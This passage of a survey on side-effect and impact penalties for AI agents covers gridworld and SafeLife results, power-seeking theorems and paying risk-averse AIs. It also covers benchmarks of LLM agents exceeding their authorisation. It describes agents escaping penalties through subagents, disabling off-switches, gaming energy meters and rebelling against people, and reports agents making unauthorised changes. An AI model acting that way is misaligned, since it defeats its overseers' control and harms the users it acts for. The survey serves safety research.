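| Attainable utility, full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, without simulated futures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

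The full method probably beats relative reachability because of its baseline and because it penalises gains, not because it uses goals in place of states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same two changes. Each test world isolates a single known fault, so passing doesn't rule out unknown faults.

More surprisingly, the auxiliary goals did not need to include any information about crates or people. The program generated 30 of them at random for each trial, and in the crate world five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together, as their argument requires.

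The range of workable values for the penalty weight λ was narrower here than in the vase example. Reaching the target square ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The change in these values then equalled the total used to scale it, so the penalty was λ and finishing the job was worth 1 − λ. No agent finished it when λ exceeded 1.

### Randomly generated worlds

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method on a larger scale in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. It earns rewards for creating grey cells in certain places or removing red ones.

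The rewards don't depend on the green cells, which form fragile patterns. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells' final positions are from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds roughly 4 to the score. SafeLife worlds have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier tests, and a small disturbance can spread.

Random rewards over so many states would be too hard to learn, so the researchers built one auxiliary goal in three stages:

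1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what it saw into a single number.
2. That number became the auxiliary reward, and a second network spent a million steps learning how much of it the agent could obtain from each situation.
3. The agent trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares agents trained with the penalty to agents trained without it, using the same learning algorithm, PPO. Both kinds of agent had the same total number of training steps.

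| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy worlds | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Oddly, the penalty increased the task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it accidentally guided the agent towards useful behaviour during learning, but they didn't establish why the reward rose.

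They also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. The agent with this penalty disturbed fewer green cells than the attainable-utility agent in two of the tasks where little else changed, but it earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing at random, it moved erratically and usually earned nothing, which is consistent with the weakness of using the starting state as a baseline.

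In a separate set of runs in the easy worlds, the researchers varied the final value of λ:

| Final λ | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the penalty to 0.1 halved the side effects with almost no loss of reward, a smaller improvement than in the main experiment. With the penalty at 5, the agent stood still.

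Most of these agents were trained and tested in the same eight worlds. When every episode used a new world, the best setting reduced the side-effect score from 5.04 to 3.95 while the reward barely changed (32.0 against 32.1). With eight auxiliary goals instead of one, the reward fell from 30.9 to 0.2, although extra goals had helped in the earlier gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference, so the theory that one goal stands in for many is still incomplete.

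### Where human values come in

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that choosing the baseline and deviation measure for an impact penalty requires judgements about what people value. Much of the appeal of such a penalty is that it seems to avoid having to specify those values.

Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a motorway. Someone who knows the job has to design a safe default, and Lindner and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for any task that needs continuous control.

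Deviation measures have a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two processes give the same output, but one releases 10 kilograms of poison and the other releases 50 kilograms of oxygen. The AI would choose the poisonous process at every value of λ, until λ is so high that it shuts the plant down. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost.

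A designer can use auxiliary goals to express what matters. The robot spared the vase because one of its three goals required the vase to be intact. If the set had contained only goals 1 and 3, the penalty would have applied to the detour but not to breaking the vase. But choosing goals that cover everything people care about is close to the original problem of writing a correct reward.

The random goals are a partial reply, since using them protected crates and green cells that no designer had mentioned. They worked because trapping a crate or destroying a pattern closes off many possibilities. Replacing harmless waste with poison might not close off many, so the random goals might not prevent it.

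Krakovna accepts much of the objection. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, she said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special to someone. She would weight different options by human preferences, and thinks that a separate, readable penalty could still be easier to inspect than a single learned reward covering everything.

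### The open door and future tasks

Krakovna also changed her mind about the stepwise baseline. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will blow a vase over unless the robot closes the door behind it. With the robot's three auxiliary goals, opening the door incurs a penalty of 8λ/15, because the simulated future contains a broken vase. Once the door is open, the baseline is an open door and a vase about to fall. Closing the door raises the value of the second goal from 0 to 8. Waiting would now leave values of 5, 0 and 2, so the formula divides this change by 7 instead of 15, and closing the door adds a penalty of 8λ/7. The total penalty for saving the vase is about three times the penalty for leaving it to break.

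Here people want the robot to undo the effects of its own action. The ordinary inaction baseline encourages this because the door would have stayed shut if the robot had done nothing, but it also encourages the robot to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

Krakovna answers that the task reward should cover the rescued vase, by rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact instead of once for lifting it. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear end point. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its job has a reason to resist being switched off. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, added that nobody could list all the good consequences of a cure for cancer that an AI should leave alone. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and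 had no full solution.

Her later method is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. While doing its current task, the agent gets extra reward for remaining able to do a range of possible future tasks.

On its own, this would bring back interference, because a robot would protect the sushi in case a later task needed it. Krakovna therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that does nothing during the current job and then attempts the same later task. The real agent earns the reward for that task only when both agents could have completed it.

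Suppose γ is 0.9 and the later task is arranging flowers. If the robot could finish in five steps and the reference agent in three, the reward is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the reference agent would need eight steps instead, the robot has to wait and earns only 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can never complete a task that involves the sushi, so the robot gains nothing by taking it.

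Maximising the future-task reward is equivalent to minimising the relative reachability penalty, at least where chance plays no part. Let A be the reachability of a later goal from the robot's situation and B its reachability from the baseline. The reward is min(A, B), and the penalty is max(B − A, 0), which equals B − min(A, B). The robot can't affect B, so maximising the reward minimises the penalty.

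The new derivation does define interference. An agent has no incentive to interfere if doing nothing is its best policy whenever the current task gives no reward. Krakovna proved that the method meets this condition in deterministic environments. The proof fails if, for example, a customer comes in to eat the sushi only 10% of the time. The robot should then leave the sushi alone when the customer is coming and avoid destroying it otherwise, but averaging over both possibilities doesn't separate these cases. Fixing the random numbers in advance solves the problem in a simulation, but this isn't possible in the real world.

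### Helpers that escape the penalty

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve, not what anything it builds might do. In *Impact Regularization*, an overview of the field, Turner and Multicore acknowledge that an agent can get round the current formulas by building a second agent, called a subagent.

Suppose the robot builds a stronger machine and programs it to deliver boxes by any means available while keeping the robot's attainable values at exactly 5, 8 and 2. The machine helps the robot when these values would fall and hinders it when they would rise. The robot's penalty is then zero at every later step, even if the machine demolishes half the house.

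One reply is that the robot is penalised for building the helper, because it could use the helper for its auxiliary goals before releasing it. If that would double the three values, the total change is 15 and the penalty is λ. But the robot receives this penalty only once, while the helper may work for years. The robot could perhaps avoid even that penalty by building a machine that never takes the robot's orders. Relative reachability offers even less protection, because it doesn't penalise gains.

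Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is harder to escape in this way because it compares the whole world with one in which the AI never started, and the helper would not exist in that world. They have a related worry that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and they suggest patching this by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They also warn that patching ends when people can no longer think of reasons why an idea is unsafe, which may be before it is safe.

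### The cost of penalising gains

Penalising gains may also make an agent less useful. Suppose charging its battery raises the robot's attainable values from 5, 8 and 2 to 6, 9 and 3. Nobody minds this, but the penalty is 0.2λ. At λ = 5, that would cancel the one point the robot earns for a delivery. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that penalising every difference can discourage desirable changes more than penalising only losses does.

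Supporters of penalising gains as well as losses have a strong reason to accept some of this drawback. Turner and Multicore cite theorems suggesting that gaining power tends to be the best policy for a capable agent, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off-switch, while those penalised for gains too left it alone. However, this result depends on details of the simulation, and it disappeared in a different gridworld where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

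A battery and a disabled off-switch both increase what a robot can do. The formula doesn't account for which increase people would approve of, so it can distinguish the two only by how large each increase is.

### Between doing nothing and doing harm

The remaining objection is that a penalty strict enough to prevent a catastrophe may prevent all useful work. A designer might start with a very large λ, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent begins to help. Turner and colleagues suggest something close to this, but Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that the agent could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

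The robot's detour worked over a wide range of λ because it changed the auxiliary values by only 0.4 in total. Suppose instead that the only safe route changed them by 7.5, nearly as much as breaking the vase. The safe route is then worth 0.9 − 0.5λ, so it beats standing still, which is worth 0, only when λ is below 1.8. It beats the direct route, which is worth 1 − 0.533λ, only when λ is above 3, so no value of λ makes the robot choose it. As the designer lowers λ, the robot stands still until λ reaches about 1.9 and then drives through the vase.

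Lindner and colleagues expect such cases to be common in chaotic surroundings, where every action, even walking across a room, has large effects. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because an agent that can foresee how its footsteps will alter next month's weather has to count that change. They suggest comparing probabilities over many possible disturbances, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, so that effects no larger than ordinary noise cancel out. They also suggest having the agent ask its designer for advice when the penalty is high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the agent is running.

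Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the effect that people want from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random pick replaces its advice if the AI never starts. A year later, its owners announce whether the stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares worlds with and without the AI's advice, but only those in which the owners announce success. A random pick would succeed one time in 1,000. The AI can make success far more likely without being penalised, but everything else must look much as it would after a lucky random pick.

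Another of their schemes uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. The laser would miss in such a world, so supplying a correct coordinate would have almost no impact there. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working, because each would then have to act on an assumption that it knows to be false.

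## Penalising resource use and power, and limiting how much is wanted

An agent with a modest goal can still use enormous resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly, or even that its memories are real. Building more equipment to check will always make success slightly more likely. The goal doesn't penalise building equipment, so the AI never has a reason to stop. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of his chapter, applies the same reasoning to a goal of ten paperclips.

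Accepting any number of paperclips from 900,000 to 1,100,000 would not help, because the AI could still doubt whether its total was in that range. A deadline would help more. If the goal concerns only the paperclips that exist at midnight, checking after midnight can't improve the result. But the AI could do a lot of damage before midnight, and many useful goals have no natural deadline.

### A price for energy

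Designers could instead add a penalty for resource use to the AI's goal, much as L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to a training objective. The AI would lose points for the computing power or energy it used, or for its effect on the Earth. It could also lose points for reaching its goal too quickly, which would give people time to follow what it was doing. A penalty that rose exponentially with distance from the Earth would not protect people on Earth, but it might stop a dangerous AI from spreading through space.

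Suppose success is worth 1 point and failure nothing. A factory that uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) makes the paperclips, and the AI is then 99.9% sure it has succeeded. A checking project that uses another million kWh would raise this to 99.999%, a gain of 0.00099 points. If the penalty is one billionth of a point per kWh, the project would lose the AI 0.001 points, which is more than the gain, so the AI doesn't start it. The penalty for the factory is only 0.0001 points, so the factory is still well worth running.

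| Points lost per kWh | Do nothing | Factory | Factory and checks | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | Factory and checks |
| One billionth | 0 | 0.9989 | 0.99889 | Factory |
| One ten-millionth | 0 | 0.989 | 0.88999 | Factory |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0 | −0.001 | −10.00001 | Do nothing |

The highest price that gives the desired result is about 10,000 times the lowest. The price also limits everything else the AI might do. Success is worth at most 1 point, so at one billionth of a point per kWh the AI would never choose a plan that it expected to use more than a billion kWh. (That is still a lot of energy, about six weeks' output from a one-gigawatt power station.)

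This depends on measuring the energy correctly. With a penalty of one billionth of a point per kWh, the checking project becomes worthwhile if the meter misses more than 1% of the energy. With a penalty of one ten-millionth, the meter must miss more than 99%, so designers have good reason to choose a penalty well inside the workable range. No penalty on metered energy helps if the AI finds an energy source that the meter doesn't cover.

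If the penalty per kWh is fixed, the reward must also have a limit. For example, an AI might earn a millionth of a point for every paperclip, however many it makes, and use 0.1 kWh to make each one. At a penalty of one billionth of a point per kWh, it loses only a ten-thousandth of each paperclip's reward, so it never stops making them. Above one hundred-thousandth of a point per kWh, it makes none. No fixed rate leads it to make a million and then stop. A penalty that rises with the square of the energy used would do so, because each paperclip would add more to the penalty than the last. If the penalty for using E kWh is E²/20,000,000,000 points, the AI scores highest by making exactly one million paperclips.

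A huge reward in the distant future causes similar trouble, since the AI may accept almost any loss now to get it. Discounting future rewards makes this less likely. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a reward of a million points in 100 years is worth only 27 points today, compared with 366,000 at a factor of 0.99. But heavy discounting also gives the AI a reason to hurry, which works against a penalty on speed.

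### Whether a cost in the goal would hold

If the penalty is set too high, the AI will tend to do nothing, as in the bottom row of the table, because every plan is penalised too heavily to be worth carrying out. That should usually be safe, but an AI driving a car on a motorway could cause a crash by doing nothing. Doing nothing also doesn't always have the lowest penalty. If the penalty covers all the energy that the AI will ever use, an AI whose owners plan to run it for years could reduce its penalty by damaging itself beyond repair. A penalty on all energy use on Earth would be far worse, since the AI could reduce it by shutting down other people's machines.

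An AI also has little reason to delete a penalty that is part of its own goal, because it would judge the deletion by the goal it has now. Without the penalty, it would go on to run the checking project, which gains 0.00099 points but incurs a penalty of 0.001 under its current goal. The deletion would therefore lose it 0.00001 points. By contrast, the AI would gain by disabling a circuit breaker on its power supply whenever a worthwhile plan needed more energy than the breaker allowed.

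This argument applies to the formula but not to the measurement. If the goal refers to a meter reading, the AI can score better by slowing the meter down. If the goal refers to the energy itself, slowing the meter doesn't help the AI, but designers have to make sure that a trained network has learned a goal about energy rather than about the reading, even though the two would nearly always agree in training.

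An AI might also exploit loopholes in these penalties, though reaching some of them would itself be heavily penalised. A penalty on computation depends on what counts as computation, and an AI might move its thinking to hardware outside the definition. It might also invent reversible computers, which could in principle use almost no energy. But the research would itself take energy and computation, and the AI would incur the full penalty for both.

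In the paperclip example, avoiding the energy penalty would save the AI 0.0001 points on the factory and let it gain up to 0.001 points by running checks. The penalty is one billionth of a point per kWh, so the AI would use at most 1.1 million kWh to find a loophole. That may be too little to invent a new kind of computer, but it would be more than enough to persuade someone to run the checks on another company's electricity. If the AI could gain unlimited points, even inventing the computer would be worth the penalty.

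Discoveries in physics could also undermine the penalty, because the AI might come to describe the world in terms that contain nothing quite like energy or distance. It would then be unclear what the penalty applied to. Because the penalty is part of the goal, the AI would have to translate it into the new terms along with the rest. The penalty might therefore survive better than an outside restriction, though the AI might not translate it as its designers would have.

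Competition gives developers a reason to leave out a penalty on resource use, because the penalty makes an AI less effective by design. If some leave it out, their AIs will probably end up with more resources than everyone else's.

### Why many goals favour power

Energy, money and computing are useful for almost any goal, and so is staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give this idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state s as

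power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over reward functions R of [V(R, s) − R(s)],

where V(R, s) is the highest discounted reward that an agent could obtain from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

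Suppose an agent has to choose between shutdown and three other final states, A, B and C. If a reward function gives the highest reward to shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and A produces a reward function that gives the highest reward to A. The same works for B and C. If the four rewards are all different, shutdown is best in six of the 24 ways to assign them. With a thousand alternatives to shutdown, it would be best in about one case in a thousand.

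The theorem extends this argument to more complicated worlds, for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. If one choice leads to a set of lasting outcomes that contains a copy of the set available from another choice, the first choice is best for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. Shutdown leads to a single lasting outcome, so the best policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions would favour keeping the player alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

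The four-state example also shows why a penalty on resource use might help. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is best 25% of the time. If designers subtract 0.5 from the rewards for A, B and C to account for the resources that staying on requires, shutdown is best 73% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that its policy is optimal. Real agents rarely meet these conditions, although *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to policies that are only close to optimal. Turner and colleagues also describe a world in which gaining power is not the best strategy for most reward functions. They leave open when an agent that seeks power over its surroundings will take power away from people.

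Another difficulty is that "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, while designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that even someone trying to write a reward without bad incentives may find it hard. Their theory also suggests that the best policies tend not to break a vase immediately, since that removes options. The robot's reward is an exception because it makes the route through the vase the best one. A result about most rewards therefore isn't enough to predict what a particular agent will do.

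Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the wider argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with many different goals. Even if it does, an AI may have easier ways to reach its own goal, or may never consider seizing power. The theorems are a good reason to check whether an agent would lose reward by being shut down, but they don't show how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown.

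### Penalising power within a team

Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in an agent's own power. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, instead penalise the power that an agent's partners have over it. They want teams of artificial agents to keep working when one member breaks down, changes its goals or comes under attack.

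A partner's power here is the reward the agent would lose if the partner spent one step doing as much harm as it could. In one example game, move X earns an agent 3 points, but its partner can reduce this to 0. Move Y earns 2 points whatever the partner does. With the penalty weighted by λ, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the agent should play Y when λ is above 1/3.

Li and Dennis prove that this objective is equivalent to an ordinary game in which, with probability λ, an adversary controls a partner for one randomly chosen step. In the example, X is worth 3 points with probability 1 − λ and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is again 3 − 3λ. The equivalence guarantees that there is a set of policies from which no agent would gain by changing its own. The penalty must also apply in situations the team doesn't expect to reach, because otherwise, once one member had failed, the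 others would stop protecting themselves against further failures.

The equivalence also suggests a training method, SBPR, which occasionally replaces a partner's action with a harmful one. Another method, PRIM, subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step. To calculate the penalty, the program has to try the partner's harmful action in a simulator and then restore the earlier state.

They tested both in a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup. Each cook has a private pot, and they share one that is closer. The team makes eight soups with the private pots alone and can make nine if one cook uses the shared pot, but the other cook can ruin the soup in it by adding the wrong ingredient. In a second version, the wrong ingredient causes an explosion and a 100,000-point penalty. The table gives averages over five runs, with λ = 0.25 in the ordinary kitchen and 0.0001 in the explosive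 one.

| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosive | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

PRIM reduced the reward by about a tenth in both kitchens. In the explosive kitchen, it also reduced each cook's power over the other by a factor of at least 1,000. SBPR failed there because harmful actions were too rare in training for the agents to learn from them.

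This penalty could be dangerous in an AI that works with people. An operator who can switch the AI off has power over it, so the AI would have a reason to escape the operator's control. To protect people, designers would have to penalise the AI's power over them instead. The program would then need to know what those people value, whereas the cooks shared a single reward that the researchers had written down.

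### Goals with less to gain

Designers can also choose goals that make extra resources less valuable to the AI. Suppose the paperclip AI has a third plan, with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a trillion paperclips and otherwise none. The table applies five decision rules to the three plans, with no penalty for energy use.

| Rule | Factory | Factory and checks | Long shot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
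| Maximise the expected number of paperclips | 999,000 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 | Long shot |
| The same, but count at most a million | 999,000 | 999,990 | 1 | Factory and checks |
| Maximise the average of 1 − e^(−n/1,000,000), where n is the number made | 0.6315 | 0.6321 | 0.000001 | Factory and checks |
| Accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of a million | Passes | Passes | Fails | Either plan that passes |
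| Make the expected number exactly 999,000 | Meets it | Can meet it | Can meet it | Any of the three |

Capping how many units count towards the goal removes the incentive to gamble on a small chance of a very large number. It doesn't stop the AI from repeatedly checking that it has met the goal, since Bostrom's AI does this even though its goal is already capped.

Accepting any plan that is good enough is called satisficing. A satisficing AI doesn't need to run the checks, but nothing prevents it from running them. A plan to seize every steelworks in the world would also be good enough, so the result depends on which acceptable plan the AI finds first. A quantilizer reduces this risk by drawing its plans from a trusted policy. Asking for the acceptable plan that uses the least energy would rule out seizing the steelworks, but it would bring back the energy meter and its faults.

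The third rule uses a concave utility, in which each extra paperclip adds less than the one before. This makes the agent risk-averse, so it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. That rules out the long shot but not the checks, because they make success more certain. A concave utility therefore protects against a dangerous plan only when the plan is also a gamble.

### Paying a risk-averse AI

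*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AIs to have a concave utility for resources, which means they value each additional unit less than the one before. Rebelling against people would be risky for most AIs, so if an AI trained this way turned out to have goals its developers never intended, they could pay it to cooperate instead.

Suppose that such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the resources of the whole universe. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought proposes a different utility,

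u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its aversion to risk. This utility never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. With α = 0.01 and nothing to gain from a failed rebellion, rebelling is worth 0.5. If the AI gives people a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay x dollars, cooperating is worth

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).

This is more than 0.5 once x exceeds 100 × ln 51, or about $393. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to a continuing wage of roughly ten cents a day. An AI with α = 0.000001 would be nearly indifferent to risk when only $1,000 was at stake, but a wage of about $1,000 a day would still stop it from rebelling.

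No payment works if the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. If it put those chances at 52% and 51%, it would turn down any sum. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be this confident, but hopes to make deals with weaker AIs first. Those deals could reveal the weaker AIs' real goals or help with safety research.

Too much risk aversion causes other problems. With α = 0.1, an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, though with α = 0.01 it would cooperate. Forethought also warns against combining this kind of utility with a goal such as maximising human welfare. The AI might refuse a very beneficial instruction because following it would slightly raise the risk of a terrible future, or even try to wipe out humanity to prevent a worse fate.

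An AI that expected to fight a rival might value each additional unit of resources more than the last, until it had enough to win. Its utility would then no longer be concave in resources, even if it was concave in whatever the AI ultimately cared about.

### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers can't let an AI practise with real chances to take over the world, so they can only train it on small gambles and hope it will be equally cautious about large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, used written choices to test whether this caution carries over. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered them gambles with astronomically large prizes. In these later choices, a safer option represented cooperation and a riskier one represented rebellion.

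| Training of Qwen3-8B | Chose cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating cautious answers | About 70% |
| Comparing better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a "cautious" signal inside the network | 39% |

The caution therefore carried over to prizes many orders of magnitude larger than any in training. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model and in models from two other families.

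These rates are still too low for a safeguard. A model that cooperated 70% of the time in each of ten independent choices would cooperate in all ten less than 3% of the time. The prizes were also imaginary, so the test can't show what a model would do if it believed a takeover was possible. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of its authors was unsure whether developers could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse, but thought the chances were somewhat better for less advanced AIs.

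### Aiming for a target

The last rule in the table of plans doesn't maximise anything. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, develop this approach for agents that plan with a model of the world. The designer gives the agent an aspiration, which is a target for the expected value of one or more quantities. With a single quantity, a simple version works like this:

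1. The program calculates the highest and lowest expected totals that the agent could achieve after each action.
2. It picks one action with an achievable total at or below the target, and another with an achievable total at or above it.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target.
4. It sets a new target for the next state, in the same relative position between the highest and lowest totals, and repeats the process.

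If one machine makes 900,000 paperclips and another makes 1.2 million, an agent can average exactly one million by using the second a third of the time and the first otherwise. When the agent's model of the world is accurate, this method provably meets any target it can achieve. The agent gains nothing from greater certainty, so Bostrom's AI would have no reason to keep checking. When there are targets for several quantities at once, Dima and colleagues approximate the achievable combinations with simplices, which are triangles and their equivalents in other dimensions.

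A target for the average result still allows extreme results. In the table, the AI can meet its target by taking the long shot about 99.9% of the time and doing nothing the rest of the time. Similarly, an agent whose target was the Earth's pre-industrial average temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming.

Dima and colleagues see the large number of acceptable policies as an opportunity, because designers can add safety criteria to choose among them. Good criteria are hard to choose, however. Suppose an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. To prevent extreme actions, a designer might tell it to keep each day's target away from the limits of what it could still achieve. The agent then picks six apples on each of the first two days. If the designer instead penalises large harvests one day at a time, the agent does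 nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth and has to pick six on each of the last two. Both criteria lead to the extreme actions they were supposed to prevent, because neither takes later days into account.

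## Side-effect penalties in language-model agents

Side-effect penalties are much harder to apply to a language model with tools, such as one that reads a user's email or edits code, than to an agent in a gridworld. Nobody can list every state of an email account, so a program can't check which states remain reachable. It can't calculate attainable utilities exactly either, because it would have to find the best possible plan for each auxiliary goal. Even doing nothing is hard to define, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the records split between two machines.

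Researchers usually replace these quantities with judgements. People or other models decide which actions are harmful, or designers write down what each task authorises.

### How often agents exceed the task

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. A fixed set of rules checks the record of each run for success and for unauthorised changes, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of successful runs. Training that rewarded only success would have reinforced the unauthorised changes in those successful runs. The rate of unauthorised changes was 38.8% when the trap was an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% for the other kinds of trap.

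*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gives a similar figure of 19.2% across 6,864 runs. In paired tasks, agents exceeded their authorisation about as often when the extra action directly harmed safety or privacy as when it didn't. Raising the models' effort setting made no significant difference overall.

A penalty on changes to the world would miss some overreach, such as reading a private file, because reading a file doesn't change it. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the main problem in their tests was agents collecting too much data early in a task.

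### The MACHIAVELLI games

In 2023, Pan and colleagues published the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an early test of harmful behaviour in text-based agents. It consists of choose-your-own-adventure games by professional writers. At each step the agent reads part of a story and picks one of about five actions. Some choices earn points, and labels record ethical violations in 13 categories, including killing, deception and theft. The benchmark also measures power-seeking.

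*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) compares the standard agents on these games. An agent trained by reinforcement learning earned the most points but committed far more violations and sought more power. Adding an "artificial conscience", which steers the agent away from actions judged unethical, reduced its violations but also lowered its score. Agents built on language models scored much lower than the reinforcement-learning agent but behaved better.

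The same work steers a trained agent as it chooses its actions, without retraining it. Stronger steering against deception produced less deception. But someone still had to choose the strength, and a setting that suits one game may be too strict or too weak for another.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by Overman and Bayati, adapts attainable utility preservation to language models and adjusts the penalty weight automatically. It replaces the attainable utilities with scores from other models, called evaluators. At each step:

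1. The main agent scores each available action for usefulness, U.
2. Several evaluators score the same actions. One might judge honesty and another physical harm.
3. The program compares these scores with those of a cautious default action. The penalty for action a is Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(default)|, where qᵢ is the score from evaluator i.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value of U − λ × penalty.
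5. The program observes the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case. It then adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the target violation rate and η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server, and its default is to ask the user what to delete. Evaluators give the safest actions a score of 10.

| Action | Usefulness | Harm score | Honesty score | Scope score | Penalty |
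|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Delete temporary files | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Delete a whole folder | 9 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 15 |

When λ is 0, the agent deletes the folder. Between 0.23 and 2, it deletes only the temporary files, and at 2 or above it asks the user. If α and η are both 0.1, every violation raises λ by 0.09 and every other step lowers it by 0.01.

An agent that faced this choice repeatedly, starting with λ at zero, would delete the folder three times before switching to the temporary files. After four safe steps, λ would be low enough for it to delete the folder again. From then on it would delete the folder once in every ten steps, which meets the 10% target even though a safe and useful action was available every time.

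As in the original method, the penalty also applies to improvements, so the agent would lose points even for an action that the evaluators rated as safer than the default.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let λ* be the weight at which the agent always takes the default, and λ₀ the starting weight. After n steps, the average loss is at most

α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1]/n.

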